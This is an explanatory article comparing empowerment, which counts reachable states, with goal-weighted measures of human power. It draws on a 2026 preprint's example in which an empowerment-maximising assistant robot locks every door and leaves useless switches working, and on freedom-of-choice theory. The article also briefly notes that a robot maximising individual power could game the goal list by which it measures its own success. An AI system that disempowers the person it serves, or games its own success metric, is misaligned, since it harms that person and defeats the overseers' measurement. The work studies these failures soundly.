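# Why counting distinguishable reachable states overvalues control over variables nobody cares about

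## Two ways to measure influence: counting reachable states and weighting by goals

Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and theoretical biology have proposed several numerical measures of how much an agent (a person, animal or machine that acts) can influence what happens next. Some measures give an agent a higher score the more distinguishable futures it can bring about. The best known of these is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Other measures start from a list of the agent's possible goals and add up how well it could achieve each one.

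The two approaches often agree, but they differ when an agent can control something that nobody has any reason to control, such as a dial that isn't connected to anything. Each setting of the dial increases the count of reachable states, but adds nothing to a sum over goals unless a goal on the list involves the dial.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

Empowerment takes its mathematics from communication theory. A sender picks a signal X and a receiver gets a signal Y. The channel between them is described by a table of probabilities p(y|x), the chance of receiving y when the sender sends x. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set aside the meaning of messages as "irrelevant to the engineering problem" and measured information by the logarithm of the number of messages a sender can choose from. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A relay with two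 stable positions stores one bit, and each additional relay doubles the number of combinations, adding one bit.

When some signals are likelier than others, entropy takes the place of the plain logarithm. The entropy H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone observes it. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for somebody who knows X. The difference between them is the mutual information:

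I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

This is how many bits the received signal carries, on average, about the signal sent.

Mutual information depends on the sender's habits as well as on the wire. Take a panel with three buttons, two of which turn a lamp on while the third turns it off. Somebody who presses all three equally often lights the lamp two thirds of the time, and the lamp then carries about 0.92 bits about the pressing. Somebody who presses the "off" button half of the time gets a full bit out of the same panel. Channel capacity is the figure for the best possible habits:

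C = the maximum of I(X;Y) over all distributions p(x)

Unreliability lowers channel capacity. A wire that flips one signal in ten at random has two inputs and two outputs, just like a perfect wire, but its capacity is only about 0.53 bits.

### Empowerment, and why it becomes a count

Klyubin and colleagues put the agent at both ends of the channel. The sender is the agent's actuator (legs, hands, motors), the receiver is the agent's own sensor a little later, and the world is the wire. Suppose the agent carries out a sequence A of n actions and then takes a sensor reading S. The workings of the world fix p(s|a), the probability of each reading after each sequence. The agent's n-step empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

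E = the maximum of I(A;S) over all distributions p(a)

An agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same sensor reading has zero empowerment, while one that can reliably produce either of two readings has one bit of empowerment. Empowerment therefore depends on the choice of sensor, which *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses to select which components of the state count. In the examples below, the agent sees the whole state.

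Because the formula takes a maximum, it describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. *Active Inference* (2026) illustrates this with an example from Polani. A footballer with the ball has great potential influence over where it goes next, but in front of an open goal, the wish to score leaves one option. In this picture, a goal only restricts how the agent uses the channel. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) draws a similar distinction between "potential" and "effective" empowerment, but uses families of policies (rules for choosing actions) instead of fixed sequences.

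Now suppose that outcomes are certain, so that each action sequence leads to exactly one state. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, derive what happens to the formula:

1. For somebody who knows the action, nothing about the outcome remains uncertain. So H(S|A) = 0, and I(A;S) is just H(S).
2. The task is then to make H(S) as large as possible. If the agent can reach k distinguishable states, H(S) is at most log₂ k, and it equals log₂ k when all k states are equally likely.
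3. The agent can make them equally likely. It picks one action sequence for each reachable state, uses each with probability 1/k, and leaves the duplicates alone.

The result is E = log₂ k. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft, proves the same identity as a lemma.

In a grid world from the 2005 paper, an agent can step to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put, so after n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. Five steps give 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box that the agent can see and push. The agent can still reach the same 61 cells, but the end states now also differ in where the box is, and near the box the five-step figure rises as high as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. They described the box as "an extra reservoir for empowerment". The calculation counts these extra states whether or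 not anybody wants the box moved.

The count also doesn't reflect how different the states are from each other. Salge and colleagues note that, without noise, two action sequences that end in neighbouring locations have the same value, log₂ k, as two that end in completely different ones. They would prefer the distant pair because it opens up a wider range of behaviour.

### Weighting by goals

A goal-weighted measure needs a goal distribution: a list of goals g that a person might hold, each with a weight w(g), the weights adding up to 1. For each goal one works out the best result the person could get from state s if that were their goal, and then takes the average:

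V(s) = Σ w(g) × (the highest probability, over all plans, of achieving g from s)

If success comes in degrees, an expected value can replace the probability. The maximum is inside the sum, so the person can follow a different plan for each goal.

Published measures fill in this form in different ways. Turner and co-authors' POWER is roughly the best value attainable from a state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. Heitzig and Potham's individual power is computed by raising a person's capability to attain each possible goal to a fixed exponent, summing over the goals, and taking the logarithm. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares individual power with empowerment and notes that goals are central to individual power but absent from empowerment.

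V is an average probability and E is a number of bits, so we can compare how they rank situations but not their sizes.

### The two-rooms example

Suppose someone must choose which of two rooms to leave a person in. Room A has one door to city 1 and another to city 2. Room B is in city 1 and has no way out to city 2. Unlike room A, it has a dial with 1,024 settings, which the person can read but which affects nothing else. The person's goal is equally likely to be city 1 or city 2.

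| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable end states | 2 | 1,024 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 10 bits |
| Best chance of city 1, if that is the goal | 1 | 1 |
| Best chance of city 2, if that is the goal | 1 | 0 |
| Goal-weighted average | 1 | 0.5 |

Room B scores far higher on the count, but room A scores higher on the goal-weighted average. A person with these goals seems to have no reason to prefer room B.

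The dial would outscore the doors even with only three settings, which would give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Taking the logarithm shrinks the difference between the rooms but doesn't change their order, and room A would need doors to 1,024 different cities to match room B. Room A's lead under goal weighting doesn't depend on equal weights. If the person wants city 1 with probability p and city 2 otherwise, room A scores 1 and room B scores p, so room A stays ahead for every p below 1.

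The two measures disagree because each room offers a kind of control that the other lacks. If room A had the same dial too, the person there could reach 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 end states, or 11 bits against room B's 10, and both measures would rank room A first. A useless control distorts the comparison only when the situations being compared differ in how much of it they offer, and the distortion is worst when having more of it means having less useful control.

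"Useless" here means useless relative to the goal distribution. Suppose that with probability q the person wants the dial at some particular setting, and otherwise wants one of the two cities, each equally often. Room A, which has no dial, then scores 1 − q, and room B scores (1 + q)/2. Room B scores higher when q is greater than one third, which is the right result for a person with those goals. So weighting by goals doesn't always favor the room without a dial. The scores depend on the list of goals, including any mistakes in it.

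### Two things called noise

The sender controls the dial perfectly, so the dial is not noise in the information-theoretic sense, which is variation that the sender does not control. Information theory's treatment of noise, which dates from 1948, therefore does not apply to the dial.

If the dial in room B is replaced with a display that shows one of 1,024 pictures at random, whatever the person does, the end state is as varied as before, and H(S) is again 10 bits. But knowing exactly what the person did doesn't help predict the picture, so H(S|A) is also 10 bits. The difference is zero, and so is the person's empowerment.

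Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, prove a general result of this kind for a form of empowerment in which the agent chooses among policies, or "skills", instead of fixed action sequences. They divide the state into three parts: one that responds to actions, one that changes by itself but influences the responsive part, and one that changes by itself and influences nothing the agent controls. The third part carries no information about which skill the agent is using, so it adds nothing to the mutual information. Reacting to it does not help the agent either, because for every policy that depends on it, there is one that does not and can produce the same spread of controllable futures.

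They also tested the idea in simulation. They added five random coordinates to a maze with two real ones, and did something similar with a simulated four-legged robot and kitchen. They then trained agents with an empowerment-type objective and found that the agents' learned internal representations varied at least about a thousand times more with the real dimensions than with the random ones.

Bastankhah and colleagues call the random part "control-irrelevant", which can be confusing. The dial in room B is fully control-relevant, so their result gives no reason to discount it. They also show that, when the controllable part of the world is deterministic and well connected, one of the learned representations distinguishes every pair of states that differ in a controllable feature, which would include the dial's setting. They count this as an advantage, with some justification, because a representation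 built around one reward may drop a feature that a later task needs.

Control and relevance are therefore separate questions, and *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) lays them out on separate axes: whether an agent can move a feature, and whether the feature affects the reward. Applied to the two rooms, this gives four cases:

| | Matters to some goal | Matters to no goal |
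|---|---|---|
| Responds to the person | the doors | the dial |
| Does not respond to the person | a storm that makes one city the better choice | the random display |

Empowerment measures only the difference between the rows. It gives the right answer about the random display, but for a reason that has nothing to do with whether anyone cares about the display, and that reason doesn't help with the dial.

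Noise can reduce the capacity of a useless control, just as it can for a useful one. Suppose the dial turns in a full circle and slips, so that each attempt to set it ends with equal probability on any of four neighbouring settings. Its capacity falls from 10 bits to 8, which is still well above room A's single bit.

### Why the measure leaves goals out

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who devised empowerment, give an example of this in *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year. They consider an animal that lives without light. If eyes take a lot of resources to maintain, selection for empowerment will tend to remove them. But if the animal can produce a flash that its own eyes can see, selection for empowerment will keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing is "useful" in the ordinary sense (the quotation marks are theirs).

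Klyubin and colleagues left goals out of their measure on purpose. Designers usually make an artificial agent behave sensibly by writing a utility function, a formula that scores situations, but they have to write a new one for every body and every task. Evolution has a similar problem, since death is infrequent feedback and kills the organism that receives it. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a quantity that depends only on an agent's body and immediate surroundings and has the same form for a bacterium near sugar, a chimpanzee with high status and a person with money in the bank. They argued that each of these has more options than its less fortunate peers. The board game Othello offered a precedent, because players do well to seek positions with many available moves. Counting moves is too crude in general, because different actions can have the same result, so they counted results.

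The case for counting reachable states is strongest when nobody yet knows what the agent will need. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't thought about when they might use it. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) present empowerment as a guide for behaviour before more specific drives have formed, with particular tasks to be added on top. Salge and colleagues also note that an agent maximising empowerment will not look for a state that somebody outside wants if that state is not highly empowered.

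Empowerment's indifference to meaning comes from Shannon, who ignored meaning because the designer of a telephone line does not know which message people will send, so the line has to work for all of them. But Shannon's possible messages are all things a sender might select. In empowerment, the physics of the room determines the set of possible messages, and in room B that set contains 1,024 dial settings that the person has no reason to select. Shannon's argument for treating all messages alike applies here only if every reachable state is one that somebody might want.

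Counting reachable states is attractive in practice because it requires no knowledge of what anyone wants. A robot with a good model of how actions lead to states can compute a person's empowerment without asking the person anything. A goal-weighted measure needs more information, but it does not require the person's actual goal. In the setting that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study, the robot knows the family of goals the person might have but holds no belief about which one is current. Somebody still has to specify that family, and supply weights if the measure uses them, and it is not obvious how to do either for an animal, an infant or a stranger.

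## A board of useless switches preferred to a working assistant

In the two-rooms example, the person in the room with the dial could at least stay in city 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a harsher case in Proposition 2 of their preprint, where the option with more empowerment leaves the person unable to achieve anything they might want. The numbers are small enough to check by hand.

A person stands in a hub with N rooms leading off it. The hub also has a board of m on/off switches, which control nothing. The person wants to be in one particular room, and a robot whose job is to help doesn't know which one. At each of T time steps the person can try to enter a room, flip one switch, or wait. Anyone who enters a room stays there. The robot has a choice of two policies:

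- Under the board policy, it leaves the switches working and locks every door.
- Under the assistance policy, it unlocks the doors and freezes the switches.

In both cases, the person simply tries the door of the room they want.

The published example has 4 rooms, 7 switches and 3 time steps. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count trajectories (full sequences of states from start to finish) instead of end states. Because nothing is random, empowerment is again the logarithm of the count.

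Under the board policy, the person has 8 distinguishable choices at each step: flip one of the 7 switches, or leave the board alone. Trying a locked door has the same effect as waiting. Each choice leaves the board in a different state, so different sequences of choices always produce different trajectories. Three steps therefore give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits.

Under the assistance policy, the person decides only which room to enter and when. Four rooms and three possible times make 12 trajectories, and never entering a room adds one more, for a total of 13, or about 3.70 bits.

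| | Board policy | Assistance policy |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable trajectories | 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment, counting trajectories | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Distinguishable end states | 64 | 5 |
| Empowerment, counting end states | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Chance of reaching the wanted room | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximises empowerment would therefore choose the board policy, which scores 5.30 bits higher, and the person would never get into any room.

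The rows for end states use the original 2005 definition, which depends only on where the agent ends up, so the order of the flips doesn't matter. In three steps the person can leave 0, 1, 2 or 3 switches on, which allows 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 boards. The alternative is five locations, the four rooms and the hub, so the board policy still scores much higher.

Even the assistance policy's 3.70 bits include some useless control. Choosing one of four rooms accounts for 2 bits, and the other 1.70 come from being able to delay entering, which makes no difference to any of the goals.

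### Why the gap has no upper limit

With N rooms, m switches and T time steps, the board policy gives T × log₂(m + 1) bits and the assistance policy gives log₂(NT + 1) bits. Each additional step multiplies the number of board trajectories by m + 1, but adds only N trajectories under the assistance policy, one for each room the person could enter then. With 4 rooms and 7 switches, the board policy gives 30 bits over ten steps and 300 bits over a hundred, while the assistance policy gives 5.36 and 8.65 bits.

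More switches also widen the gap. With three steps and 1,023 switches, the board policy gives 30 bits while the assistance policy stays at 3.70. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the board policy scores higher over any number of steps if there are more switches than rooms. Over three steps, two switches are enough, since they give 27 trajectories against the assistance policy's 13.

The board's score keeps growing over time only if the measure counts trajectories. Seven switches have 128 possible settings, so counting end states gives the board at most 7 bits, however long the person plays with it. Adding switches raises the score under either count, because each new switch adds end states as well as trajectories.

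The example also depends on the robot having to choose between the switches and the doors. Suppose a third policy left both working, with the switches going dead once the person enters a room. The person would then have 804 trajectories, or 9.65 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment would pick that policy, and the person could reach every room. This is the same pattern as adding a dial to room A.

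The proposition proves that such environments exist for every number of goals from two upwards, but not that they are common. Several earlier assistants pursue human empowerment or a proxy for it, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say the proposition applies to that work wherever controllable features outnumber candidate goals. That condition seems easy to meet, but whether a given assistant must also give up useful control to provide useless control depends on its situation.

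### Goal revelation and the chain of inequalities

The main theorem of the preprint connects empowerment to the ability to achieve goals, using a quantity in between that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation. Write G for the person's goal, which an observer doesn't know, and ξ for the trajectory. Goal revelation is the mutual information between them:

Rev = I(G;ξ) = H(G) − H(G|ξ)

Rev is the average number of bits an observer would learn about the person's goal by watching the trajectory. With four equally likely goals, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, so Rev can't exceed 2. It reaches 2 under the assistance policy, because the person walks straight into the room they want. Under the board policy, the person tries a locked door and nothing changes, so the trajectory is the same for all four goals and Rev is 0.

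The theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Directed information measures how much information the person's actual actions carry about the states that follow. It is the sum, over all steps, of the information that the actions so far carry about the next state, given the states already seen. Empowerment is the maximum of this sum over all possible ways of behaving, including the person's actual behaviour, so it is at least as large.

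A person's goal affects the room only through their actions, so the room's states can't carry more information about the goal than the actions put there. Goal revelation therefore can't exceed directed information.

Ordinary mutual information between actions and states doesn't work for this step, because people react to what they see. In a counterexample from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the states are pure noise, and the person's only action is to report whether the first state matches their goal. The states alone carry no information about the goal, but someone who also hears the report can learn something about it. This breaks the usual rule that information can only shrink as it passes from goal to action to state. Directed information accounts for the order of events, and a 1990 theorem by the information theorist James Massey provides the inequality.

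The floor comes from imagining an observer who uses a very simple rule: whichever goal the trajectory satisfied, guess that the person wanted it. If people achieve their goals with average probability c, this guess is right at least that often. Fano's inequality, a standard result from the 1950s, limits how much uncertainty can remain after a guess that is wrong with probability e. The observer may be unsure whether the guess was right, which costs at most h(e) bits, where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. If it was wrong, there are N − 1 other goals to choose from. So:

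Rev ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂(N − 1)

The rule requires that no trajectory satisfy two goals on the list, and the calculation treats the goals as equally likely. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take the success rate from individual power, a measure that Heitzig and Potham (2026) built from the chance of attaining each possible goal in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Once the floor is above zero bits, it always rises with individual power, and it reaches log₂ N when every goal can be attained with certainty.

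For the two policies the chain reads:

| | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Assistance policy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 |

Under the board policy, a person with a goal uses none of the 9 bits available. To transmit all 9, someone would have to choose at random among the 8 options at each step, which nobody trying to get into a room does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that somebody pursuing one of N goals uses at most log₂ N bits of the channel, however large its capacity. Maximising empowerment can therefore add capacity that nobody with a goal on the list will use.

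A high success rate guarantees high revelation, and high revelation guarantees at least as much empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee any level of success.

The preprint is dated November 2026. Its authors state that Anthropic's Claude derived the mathematics, drafted the text and wrote the code, while one author steered the work and revised the prose. New instances of Claude, together with Google's Gemini, then looked for errors. The authors take full responsibility for the result. Checks by the same family of models are weaker evidence than checks by independent mathematicians, but anyone can check Proposition 2 by listing the trajectories. The chain combines two established theorems in a short proof. The simulation results are harder to verify without running the code, which is public.

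### Full information, every goal missed

Unlike empowerment, goal revelation gives no credit for the switches in this example, but it has a fault of its own as a target for an assistant. Suppose somebody rewires the doors so that room 1's door leads to room 2, room 2's to room 3, room 3's to room 4, and room 4's to room 1. The person now always ends up in the wrong room, but an observer who knows the wiring can still work out which room they wanted, so revelation stays at its maximum of 2 bits.

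Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this in general for equally likely goals. Mutual information depends only on the set of trajectory distributions that the goals produce, so reassigning those distributions among the goals leaves it unchanged. If pursuing one goal never achieved another by accident, and the reassignment gives every goal another goal's distribution, the chance of achieving each goal falls to zero.

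The paper's numerical example has two goals and a working interface that achieves the intended one 90% of the time. Otherwise it ends in a failure that looks the same for both goals. The observer learns 1 bit when the interface succeeds and nothing when it fails, so revelation is 0.9 bits. Swapping the two successful outcomes, so that each goal produces the other's, leaves revelation at 0.9 bits, but the success rate drops from 90% to zero and the floor from 0.53 bits to zero.

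The result depends on the person continuing to behave as before. Someone who noticed the pattern could reach room 1 every time by trying the door to room 4. The rewired doors are therefore only a nuisance to a person who can learn, whereas the locked doors stay shut whatever the person learns.

A version of this problem appeared earlier in research on interfaces. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) wanted to train an interface for people who can't easily operate ordinary controls, without knowing what tasks those people had in mind. They noted that shuffling the keys of a keyboard preserves the information flowing from the user's keypresses to the typed characters, because each key still produces exactly one character. They therefore added a second term, the information flowing from the state of the world to the user's commands. They assumed that a confusing interface makes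 people's commands more erratic, which would lower this term.

Reddy and colleagues tested the combined score on 540,000 examples of people using keyboards and eye-gaze interfaces. Its average rank correlation with task performance was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is a moderate correlation, but the score doesn't use a list of goals.

Reddy and colleagues' method also differs from empowerment in that it measures the information in commands that people actually give, instead of the maximum over all commands they could give. At the first time step in the hub, their score would be 0 bits under the board policy, since a person who tries a locked door changes nothing, and 2 bits under the assistance policy. Empowerment favours the useless switches because its formula takes the maximum. A measure based on real behaviour gives them credit only if people spend time flipping them.

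### How often the measures agree in random environments

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran a simulation to compare the quantities in environments that were not designed to separate them. They used 1,000 environments with 50 states each. Each state offers 8 actions and 5 possible outcomes, and each action leads to the outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. The 5 outcomes are also the 5 goals, and the simulated person picks the action most likely to bring about their goal.

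The predicted order held in all 50,000 states. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation, of which the floor guaranteed 0.274. Both averages are far below the 2.32 bits needed to identify one of five goals, mainly because the outcomes are noisy. A small part of the shortfall, 0.138 bits, comes from goals that lead the person to choose the same action, so no observer could tell them apart.

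Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the environments. Goal revelation and the floor agreed in 41.8%. With 50 states to choose from, two random picks would match only 2% of the time, so the agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare it to a coin flip. The disagreements were also mostly mild, since the state with the highest goal revelation was, on average, at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment.

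Agreement over the full ranking was looser. Kendall's tau between the empowerment and floor rankings was 0.581, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The floor rises with individual power, so the tau between empowerment and individual power was also 0.581. Agreement between empowerment and revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.863 with 3 outcomes and 4 actions to 0.700 with 8 outcomes and 12 actions.

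Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that every outcome in the simulation is a possible goal, so there are no irrelevant variables, and nobody has rewired anything. The measures therefore disagree for other reasons, such as noise and goals that share a best action. The simulation can't show how much harm irrelevant variables do in typical environments, but it does suggest that empowerment is a fair stand-in for the other measures when every outcome is one that somebody might want.

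### A floor that can be computed from logs

The floor based on individual power requires knowing how likely the person would be to achieve each goal if they had it, including goals they never pursue. Records of a system in use can't supply this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second lower bound, the satisfaction floor, from two averages that records can supply:

- P, the share of runs in which the person achieves the goal they were pursuing
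- K, the average number of goals on the list that a run satisfies, whether the person intended them or not

If a run satisfies K of N goals on average, then a goal picked at random has a K/N chance of being among them. The floor measures how far the actual success rate P is from that chance rate:

Rev ≥ P × log₂(P ÷ (K/N)) + (1 − P) × log₂((1 − P) ÷ (1 − K/N))

With four goals, a success rate of 0.9, and one goal satisfied per run, the chance rate is 1/4. The first term is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.25), or about 1.66, and the second is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.75), or about −0.29. Their sum is about 1.37 bits, out of a maximum of 2.

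If each run satisfied two goals on average, the same success rate would guarantee only 0.53 bits, because half of the goals would be satisfied by chance. With an average of one goal per run, a success rate of 0.25 gives a floor of zero bits. Unlike the earlier floor, this one allows goals to overlap.

The formula also gives a positive number when people do worse than chance. If they never get what they want and always get one of the other three goals, the floor is about 0.42 bits. Anyone using it to monitor a system therefore has to check that P is above K/N. In practice, the success rate shows more directly whether users can still get what they want, and the floor mainly adds a comparison with chance.

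The data requirements are also considerable, because somebody has to label which goals each run satisfied and which one the person was pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the floor only for monitoring. They argue that using the measurement as a reward would corrupt it.

### Could the person signal with the switches?

One might object that the switches aren't useless, because the person could use them to communicate. Flipping switch 1 could mean "I want room 1", switch 2 could mean room 2, and so on.

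Ruiz-Serra and colleagues reply that signalling could raise goal revelation to at most 2 bits, while the board's empowerment is 9 bits, so most of the score would still be unrelated to the goals. A simpler reply is that the doors stay locked, so the person would still be in the hub even if an observer knew exactly which room they wanted.

Signalling with the switches would help if the robot responded by opening the right door. The switches would then be a means to every goal on the list, so they would no longer count as irrelevant variables. The robot would also not be following either of the two policies in the proposition.

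### Who decided that the switches don't matter?

A more serious objection is that the example assumes its conclusion. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues chose the four rooms as the goals, and someone who enjoys flipping switches would rank the policies differently.

This is correct, as it was for the dial in room B. The board policy is better for a person who is more likely to want a particular switch on than to want one of the rooms. An unweighted count of goals can rank the board policy higher even sooner. If the list contained "switch 1 is on" and so on for all seven switches, the board policy would make seven goals attainable and the assistance policy four, even if hardly anyone cared about the switches.

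Heitzig and Potham's only condition on the list of goals is that every state must satisfy at least one of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop this condition, and their list leaves out the states in which the person is still in the hub. Restoring the condition wouldn't help the board, because the single extra goal "be in the hub" covers all of the missing states, whatever the positions of the switches.

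Despite the objection, empowerment is still an unreliable guide to what people can achieve. It scores the policies at 9 bits and 3.70 bits whether the person wants rooms, switches or a mixture, so it ranks them correctly for some people and wrongly for others. The objection does show that calling the board worthless requires a claim about people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues claim that human goals are few and coarse compared with the number of states the world can be in, but they support this with an everyday example, not data.

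The claim is plausible for a board of disconnected switches, but it is harder to apply when a designer has to decide which details of a real situation could matter to someone. Heitzig and Potham warn that the choice of possible goals and the level of detail in the robot's model of the world could both lead to "wishful thinking". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that a robot maximising individual power may be able to game the choice of the goal list by which it measures its own success. They leave that problem to a companion manuscript.

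## Menus of near-identical options: the same dispute in the theory of freedom of choice

Economists and political philosophers who try to measure freedom of choice also have to decide which details matter to people. They usually ask which of two menus, often called "opportunity sets", gives a person more freedom. A menu is a set of options from which the person picks exactly one. The person always gets the option they pick, so a menu with k options is like a noiseless room with k reachable end states. Ranking menus by their number of options therefore gives the same order as ranking rooms by empowerment, log₂ k.

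### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to rank finite menus by length:

- **No choice:** all menus with a single option give the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
- **Two beat one:** a menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
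- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

They also assume that the ranking is transitive, so if menu A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.

The proof swaps options one at a time. Take any four options a, b, c and d. By the no-choice axiom, {a} ties with {c}, so adding b to both gives a tie between {a, b} and {b, c}. Likewise, {b} ties with {d}, so adding c to both gives a tie between {b, c} and {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} ties with {c, d}. Repeating such swaps shows that any two menus of equal length tie. For menus of different lengths, {a, b} beats {a}, so adding c to both means that {a, b, c} beats {a, c}. An extra option therefore always improves a menu, and a longer menu always beats a shorter one.

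Pattanaik and Xu called this rule a "naive principle" and did not recommend it. According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of Choice and Diversity of Options*, they saw their result as a sort of impossibility theorem, showing that at least one axiom had to be dropped. In their example, a menu with only a train counts as giving the same freedom as a menu with only a blue car. If a red car is added to both, independence implies that {train, red car} gives no more freedom than {blue car, red car}. Most people would disagree. Pattanaik and Xu suggested dropping independence, because a red car adds a lot to a train and very little to a blue car.

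### Measuring how different the options are

One repair is to count groups of similar options. Pattanaik and Xu proposed a version of this in 2000, in which two cars form one group, while a car and a train form two. Van Hees objects that similarity comes in degrees. If a train, a bus and a glass of wine all count as dissimilar, this method finds as much freedom in {blue train, red bus} as in {blue train, red wine}, even though a train is more like a bus than like wine.

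Other economists have measured freedom of choice by the distances between options. Rosenbaum's proposal uses the distance between the two options that are furthest apart. But by this measure, a country that allows only the most left-wing and most right-wing political opinions would have as much freedom of speech as one that also allows everything in between.

Van Hees tried to keep Pattanaik and Xu's framework but make its independence axiom sensitive to distance. If two menus offer equal freedom, a new option should add more to the menu it is further from. If one menu offers more freedom, and the new option is at least as far from it as from the other, that menu should still offer more after the option is added to both. He shows that these requirements contradict the no-choice axiom in quite ordinary cases.

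Ranking menus by how far each added option is from the nearest option already on the menu can produce a contradiction. If the options are holidays of one, two, three or four weeks, {1} and {4} tie. Three weeks is further from one week than from four, so adding it makes {1, 3} beat {3, 4}. Two weeks is one week away from the nearest option on both menus, so adding it preserves the order, and {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}. But if the two-week holiday is added first, {2, 4} beats {1, 2}, because two weeks is further from four weeks than from one. Three weeks is equally near to both of these menus, so adding it makes {2, 3, 4} beat {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts the first ranking.

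Measuring to the furthest option instead leads to a contradiction too. These results don't justify counting, because Van Hees proves that counting fits his distance-sensitive axioms only if every option is equally different from every other, which is false of two cars and a train.

### Options that nobody would choose

Amartya Sen objected in 1990 to a different part of the theorem. Suppose somebody wants to walk home. In one situation they may only walk, and in another they may only hop on one leg. The no-choice axiom implies that both situations give the same freedom, which Sen considers absurd for "effective freedom", the kind related to what people want. By the same reasoning, someone who can already walk gains nothing from permission to hop, so the two-beat-one axiom also fails.

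*Evaluating Choice* (Jones and Sugden, 1982) uses the set of preferences that a reasonable person might have in the chooser's position, rather than the chooser's own preferences or no preferences at all. An option is significant if at least one of these preferences ranks it strictly above every other option on the menu. Adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant, and otherwise leaves freedom unchanged. Permission to hop therefore adds nothing to the menu {walk} if no reasonable person would rather hop than walk, and a second car that differs from the first only in its paint adds nothing if no reasonable person cares about paint.

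But Jones and Sugden also found the no-choice axiom plausible, and they proved that it conflicts with their two principles. Walking is significant in {walk, hop}, so {walk, hop} ranks above {hop}. {hop} ties with {walk} by the no-choice axiom. Hopping is insignificant, so {walk} ties with {walk, hop}. Together, these rankings imply that {walk, hop} ranks above itself, which is a contradiction.

Sen's example is a reason to give up the no-choice axiom. Sugden later pointed to a problem with the principle about significant options, which arises if freedom matters because choosing exercises people's judgement. Somebody facing three options of similar merit has to think about which to choose. Adding a fourth that is obviously better removes the need to, so the longer menu may give less scope for judgement.

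The exact definition of "best" also matters. In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu studied a ranking that counts the options that are *a* best option for some reasonable preference. If preferences may contain ties, someone who doesn't care how a dial is set regards all 1,024 settings as tied for best, so they all count. Jones and Sugden require an option to be strictly better than the rest, so adding more settings to the first would add nothing. But their test still depends only on the order of preferences, not their strength. If, for each of a thousand shades of paint, some reasonable person slightly prefers it to the rest, adding the shades one by one adds a thousand significant options.

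Charles Taylor made a political version of the argument in his 1979 essay *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty*, which compares Britain with communist Albania. Albania had banned religion but probably had fewer traffic lights per head. Londoners stop at lights every day, while only a minority worship in public, and mostly once a week, so counting restricted acts could make Albania the freer country. Taylor thinks this is absurd because religion is central to many people's lives and crossing a junction without delay is not. He concludes that anyone comparing freedoms has to judge which purposes are significant.

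The example is less damaging if one counts everything each rule prevents. A red light delays a journey by a minute, whereas a state that suppresses religion also closes schools, censors books and imprisons people, who then lose most of their other options. A careful count might well rank Britain first. But that ranking would depend on how many other acts the ban prevented, and Taylor's point is that a ban on worship would be serious even if it prevented few others.

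### Weighting attributes instead of options

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from a question about species: how should Noah choose which animals to save? Their answer applies equally well to menus. List the attributes that matter, give each a weight, and add up the weights of all attributes that at least one option has:

v(A) = the sum of the weights of all attributes found in menu A

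An attribute counts once, however many options share it. Suppose being a car and being a train each have weight 1, and being red, being blue and being green each have weight 0.03. If the train's colour doesn't matter, the menu {train, red car} scores 1 + 1 + 0.03 = 2.03. A menu of three cars, one in each colour, scores 1 + 0.09 = 1.09. Plain counting is the case in which each option's only attribute is being that option, and all these attributes have the same weight.

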